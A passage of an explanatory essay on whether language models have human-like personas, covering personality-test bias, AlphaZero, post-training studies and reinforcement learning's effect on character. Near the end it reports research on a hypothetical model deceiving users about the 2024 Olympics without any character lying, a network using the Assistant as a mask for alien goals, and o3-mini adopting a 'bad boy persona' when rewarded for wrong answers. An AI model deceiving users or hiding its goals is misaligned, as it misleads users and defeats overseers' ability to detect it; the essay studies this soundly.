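A test with only the first statement would make the model look fairly neurotic. Meyer and colleagues gave the full 300-statement questionnaire to 56 models and compared them with nearly 21,000 people. Bias explained 81% to 90% of the differences between models on the five broad traits, but only 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Five of the models gave the same answer to every statement. Commercial models were less biased than open ones, but they were still biased.

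This is strong evidence against published personality profiles that rank one model as more extraverted or anxious than another. It is weaker evidence that models have no character, because a poor test can miss traits that exist. The steering experiments changed what a model did and didn't rely on its description of itself. But drift and the apparent lack of lasting emotional states suggest that a persona is less stable than a human personality.

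### Skill without a persona

In 2017 researchers at DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It started with random weights and the rules of each game, and reached a superhuman level without any human games to imitate. It had a value function but no persona. Marks and colleagues cite this work as proof that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from a simulated character.

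AlphaFold has no persona either. These systems show that a neural network can become very good at something without acquiring a human-like character. Language models seem to acquire one because, unlike these systems, they learn from human text.

AlphaZero and AlphaFold are also far narrower than language models, which complicates the comparison. Breadth itself might produce a persona, whatever a system learns from. The best evidence against this is DeepMind's AdA, which adapted to new tasks without training on human text, but it couldn't do anything outside its simulated world. Nobody has built a system as broad as a language model without using human text, perhaps because no other source covers so many subjects so cheaply.

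### Whether reinforcement learning erodes the character

Developers now train language models extensively with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, rewarding them only for correct answers. This is closer to AlphaZero's training than to imitating people. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes the difference in code repair. Models that imitate human programmers make small, human-like repairs that often don't work, while models trained only on correctness are better at fixing the fault, but the reward doesn't encourage them to do it as a person would. With enough of this training, the human-like character might fade.

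The best measurements so far come from *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). They collected about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants in psychology experiments and tested how well language models predicted each response. In one experiment, participants decided whether "bunkpunk" was an English word. Post-trained models nearly always predicted people's responses less well than the base models they came from. The gap was 0.14 standard deviations for models trained to reason and 0.11 for those trained to follow instructions.

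The gap for instruction-following models has also grown over four generations of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Generation | Gap between base and post-trained models (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

These effects are small, and they concern how well a model predicts people's behavior, not its character. People make mistakes in reasoning experiments, so a model that learns to avoid those mistakes gets worse at predicting them. A logician's own answers to logic puzzles are also a poor guide to most people's answers, but the logician still has a human personality. Binz and colleagues also did not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the rest of post-training. Further training doesn't inevitably make predictions worse, since a model trained further on data from human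 experiments became better at predicting people's behavior in experiments it hadn't seen.

Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can change the character without removing it. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for giving wrong answers. Its written reasoning sometimes adopted a "bad boy persona", although nobody had shown it examples of a villain. Sofroniew and colleagues examined records of Claude's reinforcement learning and found that the "panicked" vector was active when a program Claude was using got stuck. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) notes that research on this kind of training has paid little attention to how it affects models' responses to different personas, so there is little other evidence.

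Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network only simulates characters, and any goals belong to them. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. They illustrate a possibility in between with a hypothetical model trained to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could portray a character who lies about it, or switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case the model deceives the user although no character is lying, so studying the characters' motives wouldn't reveal the deception.

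A language model's preferences can affect text outside the Assistant's replies. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tossed a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water supply, and had the model finish the user's sentence. It wrote "heads", which meant the puzzle, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The finished model is therefore doing more than predicting what a user would write, but the result doesn't show whether the preference belongs to the Assistant or to the network as a whole.

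Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, but Marks and colleagues found the persona selection model no less useful by the end of the year. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and they developed the theory themselves. They expect that much more post-training could eventually produce behaviour that no persona explains, especially if models learn jobs unlike anything in human writing, such as running hundreds of factories from raw sensor data. But each new model is also pretrained on text about earlier AI assistants, which gives it a ready-made character to imitate.
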